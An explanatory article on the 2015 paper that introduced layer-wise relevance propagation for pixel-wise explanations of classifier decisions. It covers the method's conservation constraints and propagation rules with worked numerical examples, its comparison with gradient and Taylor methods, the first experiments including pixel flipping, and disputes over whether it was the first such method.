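# Layer-wise relevance propagation: the 2015 paper by Bach, Binder, Montavon, Klauschen, Müller and Samek

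## The question the paper asked and the answers available in 2015

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining individual decisions of an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories such as "cat" or "bus". LRP takes the score that the classifier gave to one category and passes it back through the classifier's stages of computation until every pixel has a number, which is positive if the pixel counted for the category and negative if it counted against it. A picture coloured by these numbers is called a heatmap. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in the journal PLOS ONE in 2015, under the title *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Classifiers were already used in image search, robotics and medical imaging, but the people relying on them usually got a decision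 without an explanation.

### What a classifier computes

A digital image is a list of numbers. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the paper's experiments, is a list of 784. A neural network turns such a list into a score by way of layers of simple units called neurons. Neuron j takes the numbers xᵢ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products together with a constant bⱼ (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function g:

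zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ  and  xⱼ = g(zⱼ)

The result xⱼ is the neuron's activation, which is an input to the next layer. The product xᵢwᵢⱼ, or zᵢⱼ for short, is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. A common choice for g is the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs 3 and 1, weights 2 and −4, and a bias of 1 has a sum of 3, so its output is 3. If the second input rises to 2, the sum drops to −1 and the output is 0.

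Training on labelled images sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The last layer has one neuron per category, and each neuron's output is the score f(x) for its category. In the paper's convention, a positive score means the category is present, a negative score means it is absent, and zero means the greatest uncertainty.

The activation functions make explanation hard because they make the effect of one pixel depend on all the others. In the example, once the sum has fallen to −1, a small change to either input has no effect. Without activation functions, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum, and each pixel's contribution could be read directly from it.

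The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one per pixel. Each is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is quick to compute because backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, finds all the derivatives in a single backward pass.

A large part of the paper concerns an older kind of classifier, the bag-of-words model. The program describes many small regions of the image by vectors that capture local shape or colour. It compares these vectors with a fixed vocabulary of typical ones, called "visual words", and sums up how strongly each word occurs, as one might summarise a text by counting its words. A support vector machine then scores this summary by its similarity to training examples, measured by a function called a kernel. Bach and colleagues still found these models strong when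 there were few training images, which tended to make neural networks overfit.

### For or against, and by how much

The paper's question is about one image and one score. How much did each pixel of this picture contribute to f(x), and in which direction? The authors wanted a number Rᵢ for every pixel, its relevance, such that

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ Rᵢ

with positive values for evidence that the category is present and negative values for evidence against it. They also wanted to get these numbers from classifiers that somebody else had already trained, without retraining them and without anyone outlining objects by hand.

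Asking why a network made a single prediction is narrower than asking what it has learned. Other researchers had searched for the input that most strongly activates a given neuron, or had fitted a decision tree to imitate a whole network. Neither method explains why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat.

Even for a single score, though, an explanation can measure two quite different things. A sensitivity map shows how strongly the score would react to a tiny change in each pixel, so it consists of the gradient or of the gradient's size. A decomposition divides the score itself among the pixels. The difference is easiest to see in a linear model with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), whatever the input. The natural decomposition consists of the two products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which add up to f. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, in *Interpreting Individual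 Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, worked through a case in 2013 in which both weights are 2:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Gradient | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 4 | (2, 2) | (6, −2) |
| (−1, 3) | 4 | (2, 2) | (−2, 6) |

The gradient is the same in both rows. The products show that the positive score came mainly from the first input in one row and from the second in the other, partly offset each time by negative contributions.

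The two approaches differ in the same way on real photographs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compared them on a picture of a scooter. The sensitivity map highlighted parts of the empty street, because drawing something scooter-like there would have raised the score, while the LRP heatmap highlighted the scooter.

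Someone who wants to alter a picture until the classifier's decision changes needs the sensitivities, and someone auditing the decision needs the division of the output among pixels. But the division depends on which colour is coded as 0. In the linear model, a pixel with the value 0 gets a share of 0 whatever its weight, so blank paper coded as 0 can never be evidence. For some of their digit experiments, Bach and colleagues coded white as −1 and black as 1 so that the network could also use blank areas as evidence.

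Researchers outside Berlin later drew the same distinction. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) wanted to find out which of a learning program's actions had earned a reward that arrived much later. They rejected sensitivity analysis because it measures only the effect of slightly perturbing an action, not what the action contributed. They listed LRP among three suitable methods but preferred one of the other two.

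### Why the authors rejected gradients

Sensitivity maps were the obvious tool at the time, partly because of earlier work by Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the 2015 paper's authors. He had co-written *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010), which based its explanations on local gradients. Bach and colleagues nevertheless gave two reasons against using derivatives evaluated at the image itself.

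The gradient of a classifier's score function f at an input x has no direct relationship to the value f(x). Adding 100 to f changes every score but no gradient, so a map built from the gradient cannot explain where the score came from.

The other follows from taking zero as the reference. To explain why a score is 4 and not 0, one should compare the image with images that score 0. The gradient at x does not necessarily point towards a nearby image that scores 0. It may point to a local optimum where the score still has the same sign, in which case it gives weight to directions that have little to do with the boundary between "cat" and "no cat".

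Both are good reasons not to treat the gradient alone as a division of the score. Neither addresses gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel by its derivative and so recovers the products in the linear model. Later critics found that one of LRP's own rules gives the same result in ReLU networks.

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced a third approach, deconvolution, in 2013. It also runs backwards from the upper layers of a network to the pixels, applying a ReLU to keep the intermediate maps from going negative. Bach and colleagues wrote that it was meant to reconstruct the input pattern behind a response, whereas they wanted to reconstruct the decision. Deconvolution also worked only for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and its pixel values need not add up to the score. Karen Simonyan and colleagues had interpreted it as an approximation to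 the gradient, in which case the objections above would apply to it too.

### Taylor-type decomposition

If the gradient at the image is the wrong one, a natural repair is to take it at a point where the score is zero. This was the paper's other proposal besides LRP. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near some point by its value there plus slope times distance. Choose a point x̃ with f(x̃) = 0, a root, and the first term vanishes:

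f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃)

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. It equals the difference between the pixel's value in the image and its value at the root, multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that pixel at the root.

The shares depend on which root is chosen, and even the linear model has many. With both weights at 2 and the input (3, −1), the origin is a root and yields shares of 6 and −2. The nearest root, (2, −2), yields 2 and 2, so the second input no longer appears to count against the category. In any linear model, the nearest root gives shares proportional to the squared weights, which is again a sensitivity map, rescaled to add up to the score. Bach and colleagues asked for a root close to the image, because the approximation generally gets worse with distance, and suggested averaging if several roots were equally good. They otherwise left the choice open.

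It is hard to find a useful root, an image with a score of zero, for a neural network. One method is to search close to the original image. But a change too small for a person to notice can push the score across zero, and the root then looks just like the original, so the difference between the two is uninformative. Another method is to draw a straight line from the image to one that the classifier scores with the opposite sign. If f is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on the line, and repeated halving finds such a point. But natural images are thinly scattered in the space of all possible pixel values, so most points on the line don't resemble any photograph the network has seen, and Bach et al. expected equally poor decompositions from them.

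The paper uses Taylor expansion around a root mainly in its bag-of-words half. Some kernels are sums over the individual visual words, so the score splits exactly among them. For others, including the widely used Gaussian kernel, the paper uses the expansion instead. LRP itself needs no point other than the image. It redistributes the score one layer at a time while keeping the total the same, and it does not require the neurons to have derivatives.

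### The authors and their institutions

The six authors were Sebastian Bach, Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Frederick Klauschen, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek, with Bach and Binder as equal first authors. Bach and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2014, and it appeared on 10 July 2015. Klauschen worked at the Charité hospital in Berlin, and the other five listed the machine learning group of the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin as an affiliation. Bach and Samek also belonged to the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), Binder to the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and Müller to Korea University in Seoul.

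Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin. His publication list at Fraunhofer HHI includes the 2015 paper under "Bach S" and has 2016 entries under both surnames.

The paper does not name BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, because the institute did not exist in 2015. Its name is now often attached to the method. BIFOLD says it grew out of two older centres, the Berlin Big Data Center and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning, in 2019, while Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, says it emerged in 2020. According to BIFOLD, the official announcement came on 15 January 2020, but in April of that year Duppé (2020), in *The Berlin Institute for Foundations of Learning and Data BIFOLD*, still described the centres as merging.

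The paper is linked to BIFOLD through Müller and TU Berlin, where BIFOLD is based. The Big Data Center partly funded Müller's work on the paper. He headed the Center for Machine Learning from 2018 and became one of BIFOLD's directors. The paper predates BIFOLD, so the institute was applying its name retroactively when it credited the work to "TU Berlin/BIFOLD" in its own retrospective.

### Was it the first general method?

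BIFOLD's July 2025 retrospective, *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, presents LRP as "the first general method for systematically explaining neural network decisions". The version from its partner institute, Fraunhofer HHI, has the same title and makes the same claim.

The claim is hard to defend if taken literally. Gradients exist for any differentiable network, and Bach and colleagues cited reviews from 2003 and 2004 in which ecologists compared partial derivatives, perturbations and other ways of ranking a network's inputs. A 2010 method by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, which the paper did not cite, treats any classifier as a black box and probes it with altered inputs. Landecker and colleagues objected that the number of possible inputs to sample grows exponentially, but that objection concerns the method's computational demands and reliability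 rather than its generality.

Landecker and colleagues published an algorithm called contribution propagation a year before the Berlin group submitted its paper, so LRP was not the first method to divide a network's score among its inputs by working backwards through the layers, either. They calculated each top-level feature's contribution to a linear classifier using a method from a 2006 paper by Brett Poulin and colleagues. Then they worked down layer by layer, dividing each node's contribution among the nodes that feed it. Each of those nodes gets a fraction between 0 and 1, and the fractions add up to 1, so the total contribution stays the same from layer to layer.

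They also used the results much as LRP's authors later would. In a test where the classifier separated chairs from dalmatians with an average accuracy of 94%, they judged by eye that it had classified 5 of the 60 test images correctly more because of the background than the object. The 2015 paper cites neither this work nor Poulin's. A year later, Samek and four of his co-authors on that paper listed both alongside LRP as decomposition approaches.

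However, contribution propagation was less developed than layer-wise relevance propagation. Landecker and colleagues expected it to work for feed-forward networks in general, but they gave rules only for the parts of one four-layer model and left convolutions to future work. The units in that model either measure the distance to a stored pattern or select a maximum. Since their fractions are never negative, evidence against a category can enter only at the final classifier. Bach and colleagues supplied rules for the weighted sums that make up ordinary neural networks, let the sign of the evidence change at any layer, and ran the method on a ready-made network with 1,000 categories. BIFOLD was accurate when it more cautiously called layer-wise relevance propagation "one of the first methods" in the news item announcing its retrospective.

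## The authors' answer: conserved relevance and the rules that distribute it

Bach and colleagues defined layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by a set of constraints, and any procedure that satisfies them counts as LRP. Two people can therefore apply LRP to the same picture and classifier and get different heatmaps.

### The constraints

One constraint concerns whole layers. The relevance of the output neuron is the score f(x) itself, and the relevances in every layer below must add up to the same number:

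f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σ (relevance of all pixels)

Here j runs over the neurons of one layer and i over those of the layer below. This is the conservation principle, and at the lowest layer it divides the score among the pixels, as the authors wanted.

A stricter constraint concerns single neurons. Let R(i←j) be the part of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i, one of its inputs. The authors called these amounts messages. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages it receives, Rᵢ = Σⱼ R(i←j), and the constraint is that every neuron passes on exactly what it has:

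Σᵢ R(i←j) = Rⱼ

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by several of LRP's inventors, compares the conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

If every neuron obeys the stricter constraint, the layer totals must be equal. To see this, add up the relevances of the upper layer, replace each one by its messages, and then group the messages by receiver instead of by sender:

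Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Σᵢ R(i←j) = Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i←j) = Σᵢ Rᵢ

The reverse does not hold, because one neuron could pass on too much and another too little by the same amount.

Bach and colleagues used a linear classifier to show that conserving the total is not enough. In the linear model from the previous section, with both weights at 2 and the input (3, −1), the products are 6 and −2, and the score is 4. One rule divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of the products, so the first input gets 4 × 6/8 = 3 and the second gets 4 × 2/8 = 1. These add up to the score, but the second input gets positive relevance even though it lowered the score. Under this rule, relevance always takes the sign of the score, so it could never show evidence against the category in a picture that the classifier accepts. The authors thought this unrealistic for many problems. They preferred to give each input its own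 product plus an equal share of the bias, which here yields 6 and −2. Since both rules conserve the score, this preference depends on an idea of what relevance should mean.

### The basic rule

When the network classifies a picture, neuron i feeds the contribution zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ into neuron j. If j is a linear output neuron without a bias, its relevance is simply the sum of these contributions, and each input can have its own contribution back. For a neuron further down, the relevance Rⱼ usually differs from the sum zⱼ, because it depends on what the later layers did with the neuron's output. The authors kept the proportions and rescaled them. Neuron i gets the same fraction of Rⱼ as it supplied of zⱼ:

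R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, two ReLU neurons, a linear output and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 3
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 4x₂) = 2
f = 3h₁ − 2h₂ = 5

The output has a relevance of 5. It received 9 from h₁ and −4 from h₂, so these are their relevances. The sum in h₁ is 3, with 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. x₁ therefore gets 4/3 of the relevance of 9, which is 12, and x₂ gets −1/3 of it, which is −3. The sum in h₂ is 2, with −2 from x₁ and 4 from x₂, so its relevance of −4 splits into 4 for x₁ and −8 for x₂. In total, x₁ gets 12 + 4 = 16 and x₂ gets −3 − 8 = −11, which add up to the output's relevance of 5.

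Although h₂ has negative relevance, x₁ gets a positive amount from it because x₁ made h₂ smaller and h₂ counts against the category, so x₁ helped the score here too. The sign flips whenever an input's contribution has the opposite sign from the neuron's overall sum. Multiplying out the network confirms the result. While both ReLU neurons are active, f = 8x₁ − 11x₂, and the basic rule has returned the values of these two terms.

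Biases spoil the exact sum. The neuron from the previous section with contributions of 6 and −4 and a bias of 1 has a sum of 3. If its relevance is also 3, the basic rule sends 6 and −4 to the inputs, which makes 2. The missing 1 stays with the bias. In general

Σᵢ R(i←j) = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

and a bias with the opposite sign to zⱼ adds relevance instead of absorbing it. With a bias of −1, the same neuron has a sum of 1, and a relevance of 1 turns into messages worth 2.

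The authors' first rule satisfies their own constraint only approximately. They suggested redistributing the missing relevance among the inputs "if necessary". *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) instead leaves the bias out of the basic rule's denominator, which restores the exact total. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) describes the treatment of biases as central to conservation and notes that LRP variants differ on it. For layers that normalise their inputs, some methods spread the bias evenly, some exclude it from the redistribution, and some omit it. Others, such as *Playing the network backward* (2026), just state that relevance is conserved except for what biases and stabilizers absorb.

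### The epsilon rule

The basic rule has a worse problem when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives 10 and −9.9, so that its sum zⱼ is 0.1. If its relevance is 1, the rule splits that into messages of 100 and −99. These still add up to 1, but each is far larger than the original relevance, and the same thing can happen again in the next layer down. When zⱼ is 0, the rule is undefined.

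The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the sign of zⱼ so that it always moves away from zero:

R(i←j) = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here sign(0) counts as +1. Compared with the basic rule, this multiplies every message from neuron j by |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε). If the neuron's sum zⱼ is large in magnitude compared with ε, its messages barely change. In the example with 10 and −9.9, an ε of 1 shrinks the messages to about 9.1 and −9.

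The stabilizer makes some of the relevance disappear. With ε = 1 throughout the small network, h₁ and h₂ get 7.5 and about −3.33, and the inputs get about 9.72 and −6.32. The input values add up to 3.40, so about 1.60 of the score of 5 is lost. As ε grows, the loss approaches the whole score. Bach and colleagues used no stabilizer in their digit experiments for this reason, noting that the loss mattered most when they asked about a category other than the true one.

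The loss can also be useful. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, note that it can make the results sparser and less noisy, because only the most salient relevance remains as ε grows. With photographs, Bach and colleagues found that a larger ε gave coarser maps with less negative evidence. They suggested that much of the negative relevance comes from neurons whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, which ε dampens most. They had checked this on only a few images and called the argument qualitative. A user who raises ε to clean up a picture may therefore also remove the evidence against the category.

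### The alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule avoids cancellation by never adding positive and negative contributions together. Let zⱼ⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j, including the bias if it is positive, and zⱼ⁻ the corresponding sum of the negative ones. Then

R(i←j) = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ,  with α + β = 1

A positive contribution uses only the first fraction and a negative one only the second. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so no message can grow without bound. The minus signs in the second fraction cancel, as *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out, so the sign of a message depends on α, β and Rⱼ.

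With α = 2 and β = −1, each neuron sends twice its relevance to the inputs that raised its sum and the negative of its relevance to those that lowered it. In the small network, h₁ gets 10 and h₂ gets −5. h₁ then sends 20 to x₁ and −10 to x₂, while h₂ sends 5 to x₁ and −10 to x₂. The final scores are 25 for x₁ and −20 for x₂.

With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. The output's full relevance of 5 goes to h₁ and then to x₁, so x₂ gets none. This setting keeps the numbers small and never shows evidence against a category that scored positive. The authors later derived it from deep Taylor decomposition.

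Bach and colleagues used a third setting, α = β = ½, to illustrate how the total behaves. It gives h₁, h₂ and both inputs a relevance of 2.5 each. Every relevance has the sign of the score, even though the translation paper describes this setting as treating positive and negative contributions as equally important. The authors' own counterexample had the same fault. Relevance keeps the score's sign for any β from 0 to 1, so anyone who wants to see negative evidence has to choose a negative β.

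A negative β also fixes the ratio of negative to positive messages from each neuron at −β / (1 − β), or 1 to 2 when β = −1. The authors thought this reasonable for ReLU neurons, which are active only when the positive inputs outweigh the negative ones. But the rule discards the actual proportions of each neuron's inputs. The three neurons in the small network received 9 of positive input against 4 of negative, 4 against 1, and 4 against 2, and the rule gives all three the same ratio.

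The authors wrote that this rule stabilises the basic rule and "does not leak relevance". It has no ε to absorb relevance, but a bias still takes its share because it is part of zⱼ⁺ or zⱼ⁻. Koenen and Wright conclude that all three rules, in their 2015 form, only approximate the output. The formula also fails when a neuron has no negative contributions, because the second fraction is then 0/0. Dropping that fraction would leave α times the relevance, which is double the correct amount when α = 2. The rule does not stop relevance from growing in absolute value with depth. With α = 2 and β = −1, the absolute values of a neuron's messages add up to three times that of its own relevance. Two layers turned 5 into 25 and −20, whose absolute values add up to 45.

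Some later papers use a different sign convention. In 2016, Samek and colleagues moved the minus sign into the formula, so their condition is α − β = 1, and their α = 2, β = 1 corresponds to α = 2, β = −1 in the 2015 paper. They also left the bias out of the denominators, which let them state conservation without an exception. The translation paper kept the original convention.

### What conservation leaves open

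| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Sum of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9 | −4 | 16 | −11 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 7.50 | −3.33 | 9.72 | −6.32 | 3.40 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 10 | −5 | 25 | −20 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = β = ½ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Four of the five rows conserve the score exactly, but depending on the row, x₂ is strong evidence against the category, no evidence, or evidence in favour. Conservation gives only one equation for two unknowns here, so any pair of the form (5 + t, −t) satisfies it. The stricter constraint still leaves a free choice at each of the three neurons. A correct total therefore does not indicate that the individual scores are correct.

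Bach and colleagues wrote that different algorithms with different results may be admissible, and they left the choice of rule to the user or to future work. They mentioned one possible further constraint, that if a neuron has positive relevance and a positive sum, an input with a larger positive contribution should not get less relevance than one with a smaller contribution. All their rules satisfy this constraint, so it does not narrow the choice. Samek and colleagues added in 2016 that a good decomposition needs other criteria, such as the ratio of positive to negative scores, and that no single rule suits every model and dataset.

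Eleven years after the paper, the choice of rule is still up to the user. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls the rule for each layer a design choice that needs justification. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose that anyone who publishes attribution scores should report the assumptions behind them. They also point out that under some LRP rules an input that has no effect on the output can still receive relevance. This happens in the linear example, which divides the bias equally among all inputs, including any with a weight of zero.

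The authors named two weaknesses in their method. The procedure is greedy because it assigns relevance in one layer before moving to the next, so relevance might reach a dead end in a lower layer and spread at random. The rules were also heuristics that seemed sensible and gave plausible pictures, but the authors had no analytical argument for dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions.

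### Why the rules need no derivatives, and what they cost

The three formulas use the contributions, their sum and the relevance from above, but not the activation function g or its slope. Once Rⱼ is known, the split doesn't depend on whether g is smooth, has a kink or jumps. But g still affects relevance indirectly, because it determines the neuron's output and hence how much relevance the neuron gets from the next layer. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 contributes nothing to the next layer, so it gets no relevance and passes none on.

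Bach and colleagues justified the proportional split for activation functions that never decrease and give 0 for an input of 0, such as the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent. If a function gave 0.5 for an input of 0, a neuron could have an output with no input contributions to explain it. The split also requires the neuron to compute a function of a sum, with one term per input. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, fits as a limiting case in which the largest value gets all the relevance. Layers that rescale neurons by the activity of their neighbours do not fit, so Bach and colleagues used a Taylor approximation for them.

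LRP takes little computation because each connection needs only one message. The network classifies the picture once, the program stores the activations, and a single backward pass distributes the relevance. Computing time therefore grows with the size of the network as it does for backpropagation. In the 2020 review, LRP took about three times as long as a forward pass. On VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, it produced 204 explanations per second. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, produced 5.8, and occlusion, which covers one patch after another and records how the score changes, produced 2.4. Part of the difference is due to the settings, since the review used 25 evaluations per image for Integrated Gradients. But any method that has to run the network many times will be slower.

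LRP needs stored activations to divide relevance, but software built for gradients may not keep them. When a network adds two numbers, for example, both derivatives are 1, so the software can compute the gradients without storing the numbers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) solves this by postponing the division until the program, working backward through the network, reaches a point from which it can recompute the missing values. The method applies conservation to each elementary operation instead of each layer, and the computing resources it needs still grow no faster than those needed for backpropagation.

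### Bag-of-words classifiers

The constraints aren't specific to neurons, so the authors also applied them to the bag-of-words model. They treated its stages as layers and worked backward through them in three steps.

They began by dividing the score among the visual words. If the kernel is a sum over visual words, each word's relevance is its own part of the score plus an equal share of the bias, and the relevances add up exactly to the score. The histogram intersection kernel is such a sum, since it compares the image with a training example by taking the smaller of their two values for each word and adding these up. Other differentiable kernels need the Taylor-type decomposition, and the relevances then add up to the score only approximately.

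The next step divides each visual word's relevance among local patches of the image, in proportion to how strongly each patch matched the word. If a word has a relevance of 6 and three patches matched it with strengths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, they get 3, 1.5 and 1.5. This assumes that the classifier adds up the matches. If it keeps only the strongest match, the patch with that match gets all the relevance. A word can also have relevance when no patch matched it, since the classifier may treat its absence as evidence. All patches then share the relevance equally, which preserves the total but doesn't show where in the image the evidence lies.

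Finally, each patch divides its relevance equally among the pixels it covers, and each pixel's relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the patches that overlap it. A patch with a relevance of 3 and an area of 100 pixels gives each pixel 0.03. The authors made no assumption about which pixels within a patch mattered, so these heatmaps are blurrier than those for neural networks, and pixels just outside an object can get the same colour as the object.

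## What the first experiments showed

Bach and colleagues tried LRP on two bag-of-words tasks, on networks that read handwritten digits, and on a pretrained network for photographs. They judged most of the heatmaps by eye. For the digits, they also devised a test called pixel flipping, which researchers still use to compare attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributes to a prediction.

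### Polygons, aeroplanes and cats

In an artificial task, a bag-of-words classifier had to tell polygons from circles on small square tiles. A tile counted as positive if it contained at least one polygon, and as negative if it contained only circles or nothing. Bach et al. then divided a larger picture into overlapping tiles, computed a heatmap for each and averaged the heatmaps. Pixels near polygons got positive relevance, pixels near circles got weakly negative relevance, and pixels far from any shape got almost none. The averaged heatmap located the evidence more precisely than the training labels, which applied only to whole tiles. It was still blurred because the local features covered up to 36 by 36 pixels.

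Here the authors knew roughly what a correct heatmap should look like, but they did not know this for the photographs in Pascal VOC 2009, a public benchmark on which they trained one classifier per category. Blue sky counted towards "aeroplane", as people at the benchmark's workshops had already suspected, while the aeroplane's tail consistently counted against that label. Faces and hands counted towards "person", but hair alone did not. Certain fur textures counted towards "cat", as did wood and plaster that resembled fur.

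All of this is plausible, but Bach and colleagues based it on a handful of examples and did not alter the photographs to check it. The heatmaps suggest that the aeroplane classifier partly detects sky, but this experiment would not have revealed whether the heatmaps were wrong.

### Why blank paper can be evidence

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. A small network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons classified 98.25% of the test images correctly. For an image of a 2, relevance for the category "6" was positive on the lower part of the digit, because a 6 has ink there too. The upper arc, which a 6 lacks, had enough negative relevance to make the total negative.

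They also compared the heatmaps with the training data. For each pixel, they calculated what share of the ink at that position came from a given digit. Even in heatmaps for the wrong digit, the pixels with high relevance were often those where that digit typically has ink. This makes the heatmaps more credible, although the comparison is with the training images and not with the network's behaviour.

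In the small network, blank pixels supplied only weak inputs. For the next experiments, Bach and his colleagues trained larger networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons, coding white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1. They shifted the training digits by up to four pixels and added noise so that the networks would have to use shape instead of position. Accuracy was about 97% after 10,000 training steps and reached 99.2% after 1,000,000.

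Blank pixels are coded as −1, so they can count as evidence. This matters for telling an open "4" from a "9", which has a stroke closing the loop at the top. If ink in the gap has a weight of −2 for "4", a blank pixel there contributes −1 × −2 = 2 in favour of "4". The heatmaps showed this pattern, with the blank gap as strong evidence for "4" and against "9". Similarly, the blank left side of a "3" supported "3" and counted against "8", while the middle stroke supported both.

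The heatmaps looked similar for ReLU networks and for networks with hyperbolic tangent activations. In the briefly trained ReLU network, the evidence spread over larger areas.

### Pixel flipping

To test whether such scores matched the classifier's behaviour, the authors altered the digits. They used the ReLU network that had trained for 1,000,000 steps, and proceeded as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for one image and one category.
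2. Sort the pixels by relevance.
3. Multiply the first pixels in the list by −1, which turns black into white and white into black.
4. Run the altered image through the network, record the prediction, and continue down the list.

If the heatmap ranks the pixels well, flipping the most relevant ones first should make the prediction fall quickly. In the two-input network from the previous section, the inputs of 2 and 1 had relevances of 16 and −11 under the basic rule, and the score was 5. Flipping the first input to −2 lowers the score to −12, while flipping the second to −1 raises it to 15.

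The authors ran the test on all the threes and fours in the MNIST test set, about a thousand of each:

| Heatmap computed for | Pixels flipped first | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| True digit | Highest relevance, blank pixels only | Fell fast for the true digit; threes turned into eights |
| True digit | Highest relevance, any pixel | Fell sharply for the true digit |
| True digit | Relevance closest to zero | Fell very slowly for the true digit |
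| Wrong digit | Most negative relevance | Fell sharply for the true digit; threes passed for eights at some stage, but fours became only moderately more like nines |

Averaged over all ten digits, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first again lowered the prediction quickly until another digit scored higher, while flipping the neutral pixels lowered it much more slowly. The 2015 paper also plotted random flipping for comparison. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) later added a test that flipped the lowest-scoring pixels first. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first lowered the prediction more sharply than flipping the lowest-scoring ones first or flipping pixels at random.

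The flipping test confirms that the classifier uses blank areas. It also shows that LRP's ranking separates pixels that matter from pixels that hardly do. But every heatmap came from LRP, so a different method might have done equally well. Flipping also suits the basic rule unusually well, because in a ReLU network a flip changes the score by exactly minus twice the pixel's relevance, as long as no neuron switches on or off. In the two-input network this would have meant changes of −32 and +22, but the actual changes were −17 and +10 because neurons did switch.

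Bach et al. had considered and rejected a more obvious test, checking whether the relevance falls inside an outline of the object. The gap in the "4" lies outside the digit, yet flipping blank pixels like those in the gap changed the prediction. A classifier may likewise use an object's surroundings in a photograph, so a heatmap can correctly show what the classifier used even when the relevance falls outside the object.

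Bach and colleagues also admitted that using digits introduced "a mild bias" in favor of their method. Classifiers learn digits well, so the heatmaps should be informative, and the features a network uses to distinguish digits are probably closer to those people use than the features it uses in complicated scenes.

### The ready-made network

For photographs, Bach and colleagues used a 15-layer network from Caffe, an open-source software package, without retraining it. The network sorts images into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge. A rooster's comb and some of its feathers got high relevance, as did the rim and handle of an espresso cup. For a tabby cat, the relevance fell on the fur and on the road beneath it, which had a similar colour and texture. The head of a black widow spider also got high relevance. This surprised the researchers because people hardly notice the head,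 but other pictures of the species gave the same result.

Bach and colleagues compared three LRP settings on the same photographs and the same network, so the differences between the maps come from the LRP settings. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative evidence, and raising ε to 100 made the maps coarser, as described earlier. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1 gave mostly positive maps. The experiment did not establish which of the three maps was the most accurate.

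In a photograph of a table lamp, the boldly patterned wallpaper got only small scores. This ruled out the simple explanation that heatmaps just mark strong contrasts, which was possible because early layers of such networks respond to edges and textures.

Bach and colleagues included two failures, both photographs of toilet paper, in which the heatmaps did not single out anything useful. The network's score for the category was low in both cases, and they concluded that a classifier that discriminates poorly also produces less convincing heatmaps. They may well be right, but the same reasoning could excuse any bad heatmap. Telling a bad explanation from a bad classifier requires evidence about the classifier other than the heatmap.

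### From flipped pixels to perturbed regions

Flipping works for digits because almost every pixel is close to black or white. Photographs need a different method, and Bach and colleagues pointed out that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road. In September 2015, Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the test in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. The team was made up of all of LRP's six inventors except Klauschen, and the same five worked on the studies of boats and horses described below. The people who devised the method therefore also designed its early tests and chose the methods it was compared with.

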